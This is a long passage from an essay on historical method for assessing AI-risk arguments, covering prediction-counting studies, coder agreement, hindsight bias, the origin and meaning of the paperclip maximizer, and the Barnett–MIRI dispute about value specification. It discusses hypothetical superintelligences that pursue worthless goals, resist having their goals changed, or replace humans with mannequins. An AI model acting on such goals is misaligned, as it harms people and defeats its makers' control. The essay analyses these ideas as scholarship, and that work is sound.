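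One item also shows why context matters. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, suggested that economic output could at least plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the fuller exchange, which Garfinkel gives in a footnote, Hanson brought up the number and Yudkowsky began his answer, "Twenty orders of magnitude in a week doesn't sound right". He then made an exception for the final stage, after an AI had acquired nanotechnology, and suggested that reaching the critical point before that might take some number of years. Garfinkel reasonably argued that even a lower figure with a delay would be extreme. But quoting only his main text would mislead readers about what Yudkowsky said, so it helped that Garfinkel printed the original words.

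After the discussion, Garfinkel said he should have explained how he chose the examples, and called the omission a significant oversight. A few years earlier he had read many old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field, and had come away with the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. When he wrote the post, he used the examples that immediately came to mind. He meant them to represent Yudkowsky's main beliefs at each stage, but realised he could not defend that description and did not want to spend the time on a thorough accounting, so he labelled them cherry-picked. He also said he might now drop the example about coherence arguments, because commenters had suggested a more favourable reading of it.

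This account matters because examples that come to mind after someone has formed an impression tend to support it. If the post had included the account, readers could have allowed for this tendency from the start.

### Counting from a fixed set of texts

To find out how common a view was, a reader needs a sampling frame, a rule for which texts are eligible that is set before reading them for the answer. The global cooling study is a good model. Peterson and colleagues searched the electronic archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979, using "global temperature", "global warming", "global cooling" and less direct terms. They also followed up references in those papers and in histories of the subject, which made the survey more complete, but they admitted that nobody could reproduce it by electronic search alone.

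The survey included only papers relevant to the climate over the next few decades to a century, which ruled out predictions of an ice age in several thousand years. It left out conference proceedings but kept a few prestigious reports that may not have been peer reviewed. It also excluded papers about causes that nobody clearly expected, such as an increase in volcanic eruptions. A paper did not need to make a forecast to count. Scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and man-made particles were increasing, so a paper that calculated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide counted as a warming paper, and one that calculated the cooling from particles counted as a cooling paper. Papers that did not indicate which effect would be stronger, or said that nobody knew enough to tell, counted as neutral.

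| Category | Papers | Share of papers | Citations to the end of 1983 | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 10% | 325 | 12% |
| Neutral | 20 | 28% | 424 | 15% |
| Warming | 44 | 62% | 2,043 | 73% |

The result does not depend much on borderline cases. If a sceptical reader counted every neutral paper as cooling, warming papers would still lead by 44 to 27. The citations are harder to interpret because people also cite papers they disagree with. A 1971 paper by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider received 144 of the 325 cooling citations, and critics had quickly pointed out flaws in it.

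The count is strong evidence against a consensus on cooling, but it can't show exactly what proportion of scientists expected warming, because some wrote several papers and others wrote none. The study also reports no separate classification by someone who didn't know what the team hoped to show, which would be a serious weakness for the much closer questions about AI risk.

With predictions, somebody also has to judge whether they came true. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study that Holden Karnofsky commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research while he was running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of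 science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so he wasn't selecting people known for having been right, though he first looked briefly at some of their predictions to check that they were relevant.

Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction and ignored their fiction. The researchers used pattern-matching software and their own reading to extract every prediction about technology they could find. They recorded whether each had proved correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to follow). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then left out any prediction that appeared to be less than 30 years ahead.

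| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, ignoring ambiguous | Correct, if ambiguous ones all count as wrong or all as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% to 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% to 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% to 39% |

The last column, calculated from Arb's totals, shows how much the results depend on the ambiguous cases. The choice of subset matters even more. Among Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about technology, five were correct, one was incorrect and four were ambiguous. The success rate is 83 per cent if the ambiguous ones are ignored and 50 per cent if they count as failures. Anyone planning a similar study should decide which subset will give the main result before seeing any scores.

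Arb's researchers collected whatever they could get in digital form, so their sample was not a random third of the authors' work. They did not try to record how confident each prediction was, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the authors were overconfident, which was Garfinkel's complaint about Yudkowsky. There was also no agreed standard for a good result. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", but he openly based this on his own sense of how hard the predictions had been, and he had an interest in the answer. To their credit, Arb published the individual scores and offered five dollars for each cell that a critic persuaded them to change.

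The software engineer Dan Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much gloomier conclusion. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu recovered the version of the list that Diamandis had cited and judged that only 7 per cent of the predictions had come true. Both men calculated a success rate from almost the same material, but they disagreed about what counts as a success. For examples of people who predicted well, Luu relied on memory, which he acknowledged could have introduced several biases.

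Even the number of predictions in a text depends on how someone divides it up. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave language models a newspaper article by Asimov from which Arb had extracted 14 predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 on different runs, and its reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17. In one representative run, 10 of Arb's 14 predictions had a match in the model's list, and seven of those received the same score as Arb's. Spicer suspected that the model had merged two of the missing predictions with others about space. He had also adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which partly explains the seven matching scores. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but they would still need a rule for when two sentences make one prediction.

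The same design would work for the AI risk case. To estimate how often MIRI asserted a particular premise from 2013 to 2019, someone could list all its papers, blog posts and talks from those years, write down search terms, and extract each matching passage with the paragraphs around it. If this produced 400 passages, they could draw 50 at random. If 20 of the 50 asserted the premise, the share among all 400 would probably lie between about 27 and 53 per cent.

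A random sample is a poor way to find out whether anyone ever stated the premise. If only four of the 400 passages contained it, a sample of 50 would miss all four about 58 per cent of the time. One clear passage is enough for a verdict of "stated in advance", so the reader should search all the passages for one. The reader needs the sample to support a claim that the premise was "central" or "what they usually said". Critics and defenders often treat a single good quotation as enough for both claims.

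### Premises that nobody stated

Counting passages works well when people state their premises, but they often don't. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Models first summarised what each guest had said about AI. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and wrote a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also marked it as explicit if the speaker had stated it, or implicit if the speaker hadn't but the argument seemed to need it.

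Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent relied on at least one implicit premise. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left about a third of their causal claims and more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated. Some of the premises that the models added are harmless. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever with writing extremely complex software and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody had ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which he surely believed.

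Other premises the models added are more contentious. The investor Marc Andreessen said that claims about extinction from AI were not testable, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models added the premise that the extinction claims are extraordinary. He probably believed this, but it is the point an opponent would dispute.

Such reconstruction could help readers see what an early argument depended on. For the history of the AI risk case, though, a supplied premise should never count as something the author stated. Koçak and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming that speakers intended to be coherent. That is a reasonable way to interpret a conversation, but it hides the possibility that an author had not noticed a gap. A model trained on twenty years of later discussion may also repair an argument from 2004 with a premise that people worked out in 2023. The reader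 should look for the supplied premise elsewhere in the author's writing from the period, and treat it as a modern addition if it is not there.

The study compared different people and did not look for changes of mind. It excluded 40 pairings on existential risk in which the same person had given both the optimistic and the pessimistic argument. Someone studying revision would want to start with those pairings, after checking whether they came from interviews on different dates.

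Two doctoral students checked the extractions. After some training, each separately worked out the arguments in 30 summaries, then read the models' versions and reported whether they were satisfied and whether anything was invented or missing. In the output from November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and the students found arguments the models had missed. They repeated the check on improved output in June 2026. Both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

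That is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The students compared the chains with model-written summaries, so they could not have caught a mistake already in a summary. They were also judging whether a finished answer was acceptable, which is easier than reaching the same answer independently, and in the second round they had seen the summaries before. One student noted that the models sometimes included a conclusion in a larger argument when the student had listed it separately, and thought human readers would differ in the same way.

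### Agreement between two coders

A stricter check is to have two people classify the same passages without seeing each other's answers. They should have no stake in the dispute and should follow written instructions for handling irony, hypothetical examples and views the author is only reporting. They can practise on passages from outside the sample and revise the instructions before classifying the sample itself.

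Suppose the coders read 50 passages and decide whether each states a certain claim. Each marks 20 as stating it, and they agree on 40 of the 50. Their answers must then look like this:

| | Coder B: states it | Coder B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: states it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Coder A: does not | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The raw agreement is 40/50, or 0.80. But the coders would sometimes agree even if they answered at random, so long as each still marked 40 per cent of passages as stating the claim. They would both say yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time, for a total of 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

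κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.58 is "moderate" on a widely used scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, though they admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. The figure is uncertain because it is based on only 50 passages, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.35 to 0.81.

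Kappa is especially useful when few passages state the claim. If each coder marked only five of the 50 as stating it, and they again agreed on 40, raw agreement would still be 0.80, and a defender could truthfully report "80 per cent agreement". But all 40 agreements would be on passages that neither coder marked, so the coders would not have agreed on a single passage that stated the claim. Kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance, which shows that the reading had failed.

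In the original example, both coders found the claim in 15 passages and at least one found it in 25, so a fair report would say that between 30 and 50 per cent of the sampled passages contain the claim. It should also publish the ten disputed passages in full. If the coders still disagree after discussing a passage, and neither has made an obvious mistake, that is a good reason to grade it "too vague to decide". Persuading one of them to give way would raise kappa, the measure of agreement, without making the passage any clearer, so the report should give the kappa from before the discussion.

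High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their reading is right. Two coders trained by the same critic may have learned the same mistake, and two who have only read about modern AI may give an old word the same wrong meaning.

### Hiding the author and date

Coders who see Yudkowsky's name may let what they know of his current beliefs, or whether they like him, affect how they read a passage. If they also see that he wrote it in 2008, they know which side of the dispute would benefit from each answer. Removing names and dates reduces both problems. It helps to mix in passages from people known to have held the opposite view, such as Hanson on takeoff, and some from after the cut-off. If the coders find the claim in nearly all of these as well, their instructions are too loose.

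The disguise will often fail, because Yudkowsky has a recognisable style and a reference to "seed AI" or GPT-4 reveals the period. Coders should guess the author and approximate date of each passage after classifying it, so that the report can compare results for the passages they recognised with the rest. The disguise probably works less well on language models than on people new to the field, because the models may have seen the original posts in training.

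Hiding the date also removes information a fair reader needs, because someone who doesn't know that a passage is from 2001 cannot tell which sense of a word was usual at the time. The coders can therefore classify the passage twice, first without the date and then with the date and a short glossary drawn from other texts of the period. If many answers change in the second round, the report should list the words that caused the changes and quote the evidence for their older meaning.

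Blinding the coders cannot correct a bad choice of passages. Two coders could agree perfectly about Garfinkel's examples without knowing how many successful predictions he had left out. The people being quoted are well placed to notice such omissions, so it is worth sending them the list of texts and the chosen passages before publication. Yudkowsky did not have time to review Garfinkel's post before it appeared, and Garfinkel told his readers so.

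## When authors later say what they meant: the paperclip maximizer

When a critic lists an author's old statements, the author often replies that they meant something else. The reader then has to weigh the original text against the author's later account of what it meant. The paperclip maximizer, probably the best-known example in the case for AI risk, has caused such a disagreement. In the popular version, somebody tells a very capable AI to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Yudkowsky says this gets his point wrong. In his account, nobody asked for paperclips, but the makers lost control of their AI's goals and it ended up pursuing something worthless.

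Chatbots that do what their users intend are evidence against the popular version, but they are much weaker evidence about whether engineers could control the goals of a far more capable machine. A critic might therefore suspect that Yudkowsky switched to the second version after the first began to look bad, and dates can settle at least part of that question.

### Why ask the author at all

Authors know whom they were answering, what they had already said in conversation, and what an example was for. Yudkowsky's earliest known message about paperclips refers to "those qualities", which only someone who had followed the thread would understand. He may also remember private emails that no search would find.

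Skinner still gave authors some authority in his 1969 article, which warned against reading later doctrines into old books. He thought a historian should not attribute to an author a meaning that the author could never have come to accept as correct. But he added that an observer may give a fuller or more convincing account than the author can. An email to a mailing list falls under the exception that William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley made for practical messages in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946). They argued that a poet's intention is no standard for judging a poem, but that a practical message succeeds only if the reader correctly infers what the writer meant.

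Authors' later accounts of what they meant can be unreliable because people forget, have reputations to protect, and describe old thoughts in new vocabulary. Yudkowsky has given a further reason for caution. A commenter on LessWrong quotes him as advising people to assume that his writing from 2001 or earlier was by "a different person" who happened to have the same name. He called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call", and the paperclip message dates from 2003. He was warning that his early ideas were obsolete and did not say he had forgotten them, but someone who feels that distant from his younger self is in a weaker position to speak for him.

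### How people remember their own predictions

In 1972, shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of one of the visits. One was that Nixon would meet Mao at least once. About two weeks later, after the visit, they unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their original estimates. Students who could not remember an estimate had to give the one they would have given just before the visit. They also marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

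Fischhoff and Beyth reported in "I Knew It Would Happen" (1975) that about three quarters of the students overestimated the probabilities they had originally given to outcomes they believed had happened. A smaller majority underestimated the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had not happened. When three to six months passed before the second questionnaire, 84 per cent of the students showed the bias.

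The students had written down exact numbers, had little at stake, and knew that the researchers could compare their answers with the originals. An author who recalls the point of an old email is usually remembering from longer ago and has more at stake.

Psychologists now call this hindsight bias and have found it many times since. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in a 2004 meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave a more biased answer than about 65 per cent of those who did not. The bias is common but moderate, and plenty of people remember correctly. In a 2012 review, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs separated three things the name covers: misremembering what one predicted, thinking the outcome had to happen, and thinking one could have foreseen it. Only the first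 is a mistake about the record, so it is the one that matters when somebody says "we always said this".

In experiments, describing hindsight bias to people and asking them to avoid it has mostly done little to reduce it, though asking them to explain how things might have turned out differently helps somewhat. To his credit, Yudkowsky wrote an essay on the bias in 2007, but that does not make his memory more reliable than anyone else's.

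These experiments are an imperfect guide to the paperclip dispute because they mostly test memory for probabilities and facts, whereas Yudkowsky was recalling the purpose of an example. A 1986 study by the political scientist Gregory Markus is a closer comparison. He used surveys in which Americans stated their political attitudes in 1973, then in 1982 stated their current attitudes and tried to recall their earlier ones. On most questions, their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to their 1973 answers. If writers' memories work the same way, someone who now uses an example to make one point will tend to remember always having used it that way.

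### Two texts from 2003

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the hostile AIs he was talking about would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the next sentence, he said that this seems extremely stupid to us only because we judge it with our "full moral architectures". He was making the point now called the orthogonality thesis. In these two sentences, he did not explain how the AI came to want paperclips or mention molecules.

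The other text, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), is a short conference paper that uses paperclips twice. Bostrom first gives making paperclips as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have and would resist changing. Later he describes how well-meaning programmers could create such a machine by making "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The machine would then convert first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

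People often call this a story about outer alignment, which is a fair but imperfect description. Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit, declared top goal, and a mistake in such a machine's goal system most naturally means that somebody wrote down the wrong goal. He also ended the passage by warning readers to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". But his programmers never ask for paperclips. The paper contains no factory owner and no order that the machine takes too literally, so in that respect it is closer to Yudkowsky's later account than to the popular story.

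The factory version of the paperclip maximizer appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI that manages a factory's production receives the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Readers who learned the example from that book did not misunderstand it by picturing a factory.

### Checking a chronology made by Claude

A LessWrong user doubted that Yudkowsky had come up with the paperclip maximizer and asked Claude to investigate. Claude's chronology places Bostrom's talk at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. It also cites Wayback Machine copies of Bostrom's homepage as evidence that the paper was added between 29 July and 5 August. If these dates are right, Yudkowsky's message came about four and a half months before the paper became public. Claude added that academics submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may already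 have written the example by March.

The chronology is useful, but at least one of its claims is wrong. Claude reported that the earliest discussion of paperclips on SL4, Yudkowsky's own mailing list, was in June 2004. But Yudkowsky wrote there about "a paperclip optimization process" on 15 February 2004, in a message that uses the word several times. Claude also reported finding no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude could have missed earlier messages as well.

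Bostrom's paper also needs checking. The copy on his website is labeled a "slightly revised version" of the published paper, and its reference list links to MIRI's present web address. Yudkowsky's email signature from May 2003 shows that the institute used a different address then, so somebody has edited the page since. Claude found that the copies saved in August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 were identical to one another, but they may still differ from the present page. A reader should compare the paperclip passages with the August 2003 copy before quoting them as Bostrom's words from 2003.

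The SL4 archive has the same anachronism. Yudkowsky's signature on his February 2004 message gives the institute's old name next to its new web address, so somebody apparently updated the links when regenerating the archive in 2013. The change is harmless, but it shows that even a mailing-list archive may not reproduce a message exactly as its author sent it.

### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky explained the example in a conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, recorded in MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (28 February 2018). He said the original scenario involved a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip, and that people had "distorted" it into a story about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. He thought the researchers who build advanced AI would never be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. The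 danger he had in mind was that it is technically difficult to get an AI to have a particular goal, keep it, and carry it out in the real world, and that if researchers fail, the AI does "something random".

He was more careful about claiming credit for the example than people sometimes suggest. Claude quotes him as saying of who invented it, "As far as I know, it's me." But he added that people had searched the archive of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips."

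Claude also quotes a December 2018 tweet in which Yudkowsky said the original idea was about "utter alignment failure". The AI would end up ranking outcomes by a utility function that "seems randomly-rolled" to humans, and tiny molecular structures resembling paperclips would happen to satisfy it best.

In February 2023, according to the chronology, he offered $200 to anyone who could find the email in which he had first described losing control of an AI's utility function in this way. The March 2003 message mentions neither molecules nor loss of control, so he evidently remembers a different one. Claude found no sign that anybody had claimed the money. The offer suggests that he sincerely believes the email exists, because it invited people to search and report that they had found nothing. But this is only weak evidence, since he would owe nothing if the email did not exist.

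### Similar ideas under other names

In 2003, Yudkowsky did write something close to his later account, though not about paperclips. On 29 May, Bill Hibbard proposed a law under which the most powerful learning machines would start with a single reward, human happiness. Experts would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In a reply dated the same day, Yudkowsky said that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this goal. He added that the system would appear to work until it had the physical ability to replace humans with mannequins.

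This reply came only 11 weeks after the paperclip message and already contains most of the later account. In it, the AI learns a goal that its makers did not intend, microscopic objects satisfy that goal better than people do, and the makers notice nothing wrong until it is too late. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* defended a similar claim in 2008 about an AI that fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

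Hibbard's example doesn't fit neatly under "inner alignment". The AI would be rewarded for satisfying the trained recogniser, so many researchers today would say that its designers had chosen the wrong reward. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had written that the scary part was somebody getting the definitions wrong, and that an AI built by people without enough understanding "would not hear what they thought they had said". In 2003 he was clearly worried about makers who fail to control what their AI wants, but he did not yet separate a badly chosen goal from a well-chosen goal that the AI fails to acquire.

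The SL4 message of February 2004 is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later account. A correspondent had suggested that an AI making paperclips might consider what they are for and move on to report covers. Yudkowsky answered that this would not matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that people who want something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". In this remark, the machine apparently does what its makers built it to do. He was discussing whether distant copies of an AI could keep the same goal, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as his theory of how accidents happen. But it shows that he was using paperclips for more than one purpose within a year of his first known mention, so it is doubtful that the example ever had a single intended lesson.

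### From "was" to "has since stated"

LessWrong's wiki page on the paperclip maximizer shows how a later account of what an example meant can come to be presented as its history. The version of 23 September 2020, titled *Paperclip Maximizer*, credited Bostrom and did not distinguish inner from outer alignment. By 5 April 2023 the page was titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* and had a historical note about what the example originally meant. The page's edit history, listed as *paperclip maximizer*, shows an intermediate stage.

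| Version | Who gets credit | What editors wrote about the intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Bostrom (2003) | Nothing about inner alignment |
| First renamed version | Conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, around 2003 | "The originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure" |
| April 2023 | Yudkowsky, on the Extropians list | "Yudkowsky has since stated the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure" |

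In the first renamed version, an editor stated as fact what someone had intended about 20 years earlier. A later change of only a few words improved this by attributing the claim to Yudkowsky and making clear that he said it afterwards. But "inner alignment" may still be an editor's paraphrase. Yudkowsky did not use the term in the 2018 passage about paperclips or in the tweet that Claude quotes, and his remark about getting an AI to have a goal and keep it could cover both kinds of failure.

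Editors also left parts of the older page in place. The renamed page still quotes Bostrom's phrase about turning space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", but now to describe what a squiggle maximizer would do. In the Alignment Forum copy, a section on motivation still states that the idea was meant to illustrate the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. That section does not mention inner alignment, so the full page gives two explanations of why the example exists.

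Claude made the mistake that the wiki's editors had corrected. In its chronology, Claude wrote that Yudkowsky's intended lesson "was about inner alignment failure", contrasted this with Bostrom's version, and concluded that the difference is consistent with the two men having invented the example independently. But the contrast comes from what Yudkowsky said in 2018. He gives no cause for the AI's goal in the sentences that survive from March 2003, so we can't tell from them that he and Bostrom had different causes in mind.

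Several LessWrong users objected to the new name. One wrote on the page that a squiggle maximizer is "a different idea" and that a shared origin is "just etymology". Another thought the paperclip story introduced newcomers to the subject well, but that the squiggle maximizer was a theory about what an AI would ultimately do. That user had seen no argument that molecular squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. In the discussion that led to Claude's chronology, a participant complained that editors had relabelled existing posts and removed the paperclip maximizer, as people had come to use it, from the record.

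The complaint is right on its main point but a little overstated, because the old name survives in the page's title and the historical note describes the popular reading. For years people used the paperclip maximizer to mean a machine that pursues a trivial goal someone gave it, and wrote posts about that idea. The site now lists paperclip posts from 2014 and 2015 under a name their authors did not use. To learn what LessWrong users believed in 2014, a reader needs to know what they understood by the example then, whether or not Yudkowsky would have approved. Authors can later correct a reading of their own text, but they can't change what other people meant when they borrowed the example.

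### Three verdicts

Yudkowsky made the earliest known public mention of the paperclip example, on 11 March 2003, but nobody has established who thought of it first. Bostrom may have drafted his paper before that date, and Yudkowsky may have written an earlier message that is now lost. Yudkowsky's 2003 mention doesn't introduce the paperclips, which might mean that his readers had met the example before, though an arbitrary household object hardly needs introducing. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips, perhaps because Bostrom thought of them himself or considered the example too minor to need a citation.

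In 2003, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both clearly stated that a superintelligence could have a worthless goal. Bostrom attributed the goal to a design mistake by programmers. Yudkowsky's two sentences about paperclips fit a badly chosen goal and a loss of control equally well, so on the five-grade scale they are "merely compatible" with his later account. Neither described somebody ordering an AI to make paperclips.

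Yudkowsky had stated the position in his later account by February 2018, more than a year before the cut-off at the end of 2019, so a critic cannot fairly say that he came up with it in response to chatbots. As a report of what he meant by paperclips in 2003, the account is plausible but unproven. The mannequin message shows that he had most of the idea that spring, but no known text from the period connects the idea with paperclips, and he used paperclips differently in 2004.

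### Weighing a later account

A reader should grade the dated text first, without the author's explanation, and then use the explanation only to choose between readings that the text leaves open. How far it should shift the reader's confidence depends on two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the author would give this account if it were true, and *b* the chance that they would give it if it were false. Then:

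odds after hearing the account = odds before × a / b

Suppose a reader considers two readings equally likely from the text alone, and *a* is 90 per cent (the figures here are invented). If the account suits the author, *b* might be 45 per cent, partly because memory tends to agree with present opinions. The odds then become two to one, and the reader's confidence rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. If the account embarrasses the author, *b* might be only 5 per cent, and confidence rises to about 95 per cent. An admission of error therefore deserves much more weight than a claim to have been right.

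The date of the account also affects *b*. Yudkowsky explained what he had meant by the paperclips in 2018, before language models gave him much reason to prefer one version over the other. If he had first done so in 2023, the same words would have been weaker evidence. But he had some motive even in 2018, because the popular version made his concern sound silly.

An author's later account should not change the grade of the old text. It belongs in the record as a separate entry under its own date, as does Yudkowsky's May 2024 note on "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". If the account contradicts what the author plainly wrote at the time, the old text should prevail unless the author can produce another document from the period. The email Yudkowsky offered $200 for would be such a document. If somebody finds it, and it matches his description and predates March 2003, the verdict on his original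 meaning should change to "stated in advance", because the evidence would then be a dated text rather than only his memory of one.

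## Worked judgement: would machines grasp human values?

The paperclip dispute was about one example and a few surviving sentences. The dispute that Matthew Barnett started on 5 October 2023 covers far more writing, which both sides quoted at length, so it is a better test of whether MIRI's arguments changed. A later reviewer called Barnett's post extremely important but "not well executed", and thought the resulting debate had essentially failed to make progress. Much of the trouble came from people answering a charge that Barnett had not made.

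### What Barnett claimed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett says that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger thought two separate tasks would be hard. The first was to specify an explicit function that ranks outcomes about as well as an average person would, and the second was to get an AI to care about maximising that function. He argues that GPT-4 is evidence that the first task is easier than they had said, and he rejects the idea that they only ever thought the second was hard. He repeatedly says he is not accusing MIRI of believing that AI would fail to understand human values.

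Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", by which he meant one about as good as a human. He did not think the problem was completely solved, but offered to consider betting anyone who doubted that systems would soon reach that standard.

An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would need a much better function. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* talks about describing "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like the judgment of an ordinary person. He also cites *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AI that performs one enormously useful engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This is weaker support because Yudkowsky wrote it in 2022,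 after the cut-off, and because it sets a low standard for the outcome rather than for the function. Someone who would settle for survival may still think that survival requires a function with very few errors.

Barnett's other evidence comes mostly from MIRI's work between 2015 and 2017. He quotes a 2016 version of *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), which is about how a machine might learn what to value. He also uses MIRI's technical agenda, a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky and the 2017 talk in which Soares used the enchanted broom. In that talk, Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective function "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about". The broom floods the room because of what Mickey failed to specify, which fits Barnett's first claim well.

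### How MIRI replied

Yudkowsky answered that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. A system could predict exactly which outcomes people would approve of without wanting to bring any of them about. He compared good predictions to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help a little but would not solve the main problem.

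He also wrote that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He said that anyone whose close reading of his old texts suggested otherwise had reached a contradiction and should start again. That can't be a general rule, because it would mean always trusting an author's memory over what the author had written. On this point, however, the texts from before the cut-off support him.

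He wished that all his past conversations "were archived to a common place", so he could search them and show people how often he had drawn this distinction. Bensinger appealed instead to the absence of contrary statements. If MIRI had ever believed that alignment was hard because machines were bad at language, he wrote, it should be easy to find Yudkowsky or Soares saying so at some point in 20 years. The challenge is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of the record anyone has searched, and neither side reported a systematic search.

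Bensinger also went through Barnett's quotations one by one, because he thought detailed evidence would be more convincing than Yudkowsky and Soares repeating what they used to believe. Barnett had described a diagram from the 2017 talk, with one arrow for specifying an AI's objectives and another for getting the AI to maximise them. He then quoted Soares as saying that the serious question was how to ensure "that the objectives we've specified are correct". Bensinger pointed out that Barnett had put this sentence in the wrong place. It came from the very start of the talk, where Soares was introducing a quotation from Stuart Russell.

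Barnett's post now pairs the diagram with a different sentence, in which Soares says the critical work is mostly in designing a good way for a system to learn values, and in correctly connecting the part that chooses actions to the resulting objective. The correction helped Barnett, since the new sentence covers both of his problems.

Another of Barnett's quotations looks weaker in context. Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". He then discussed whether the method would still work after the AI changed how it represented the person, for example from a simple set of wants to a collection of cells and atoms. Bensinger took Soares to mean finding the human's preferences inside the AI's own model and connecting them to its goals. The January 2015 version supports Bensinger's reading, because it proposes marking off part of the AI's model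 as the "model of the operator" and using the preferences found there to rate outcomes.

Bensinger conceded that "value specification" was a confusingly vague term. He recalled that MIRI had reluctantly settled on it in 2014 as a name for whatever part of alignment would remain once people could get an AI to reliably maximise something simple, such as the amount of diamond in the universe. MIRI had thought this part "smallish but nontrivial". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* has a section called "Value Specification", which corresponds to "The Value Learning Problem" in an older version by Soares and Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Two people could easily use these terms for different things without noticing.

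Soares thought Barnett had misunderstood him, and quoted the abstract of his own paper, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". That sentence is from the later, published version. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper on 29 January, gives a different abstract, where the warning is that a machine will act as programmed and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". This sounds more like Barnett's first claim than Soares's defence, but the body of the January paper already makes the point Soares was defending, so the difference between the abstracts does not show that he changed his mind.

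Other participants tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. One told Yudkowsky that everyone agreed he had expected superintelligence to understand people, and that the dispute was "entirely about the things that you encounter before superintelligence". Another said that GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, so quotations about what a superintelligence could do were irrelevant. Both were right, since Barnett had not contested the good evidence that MIRI's side had about superintelligence.

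### Four claims and their grades

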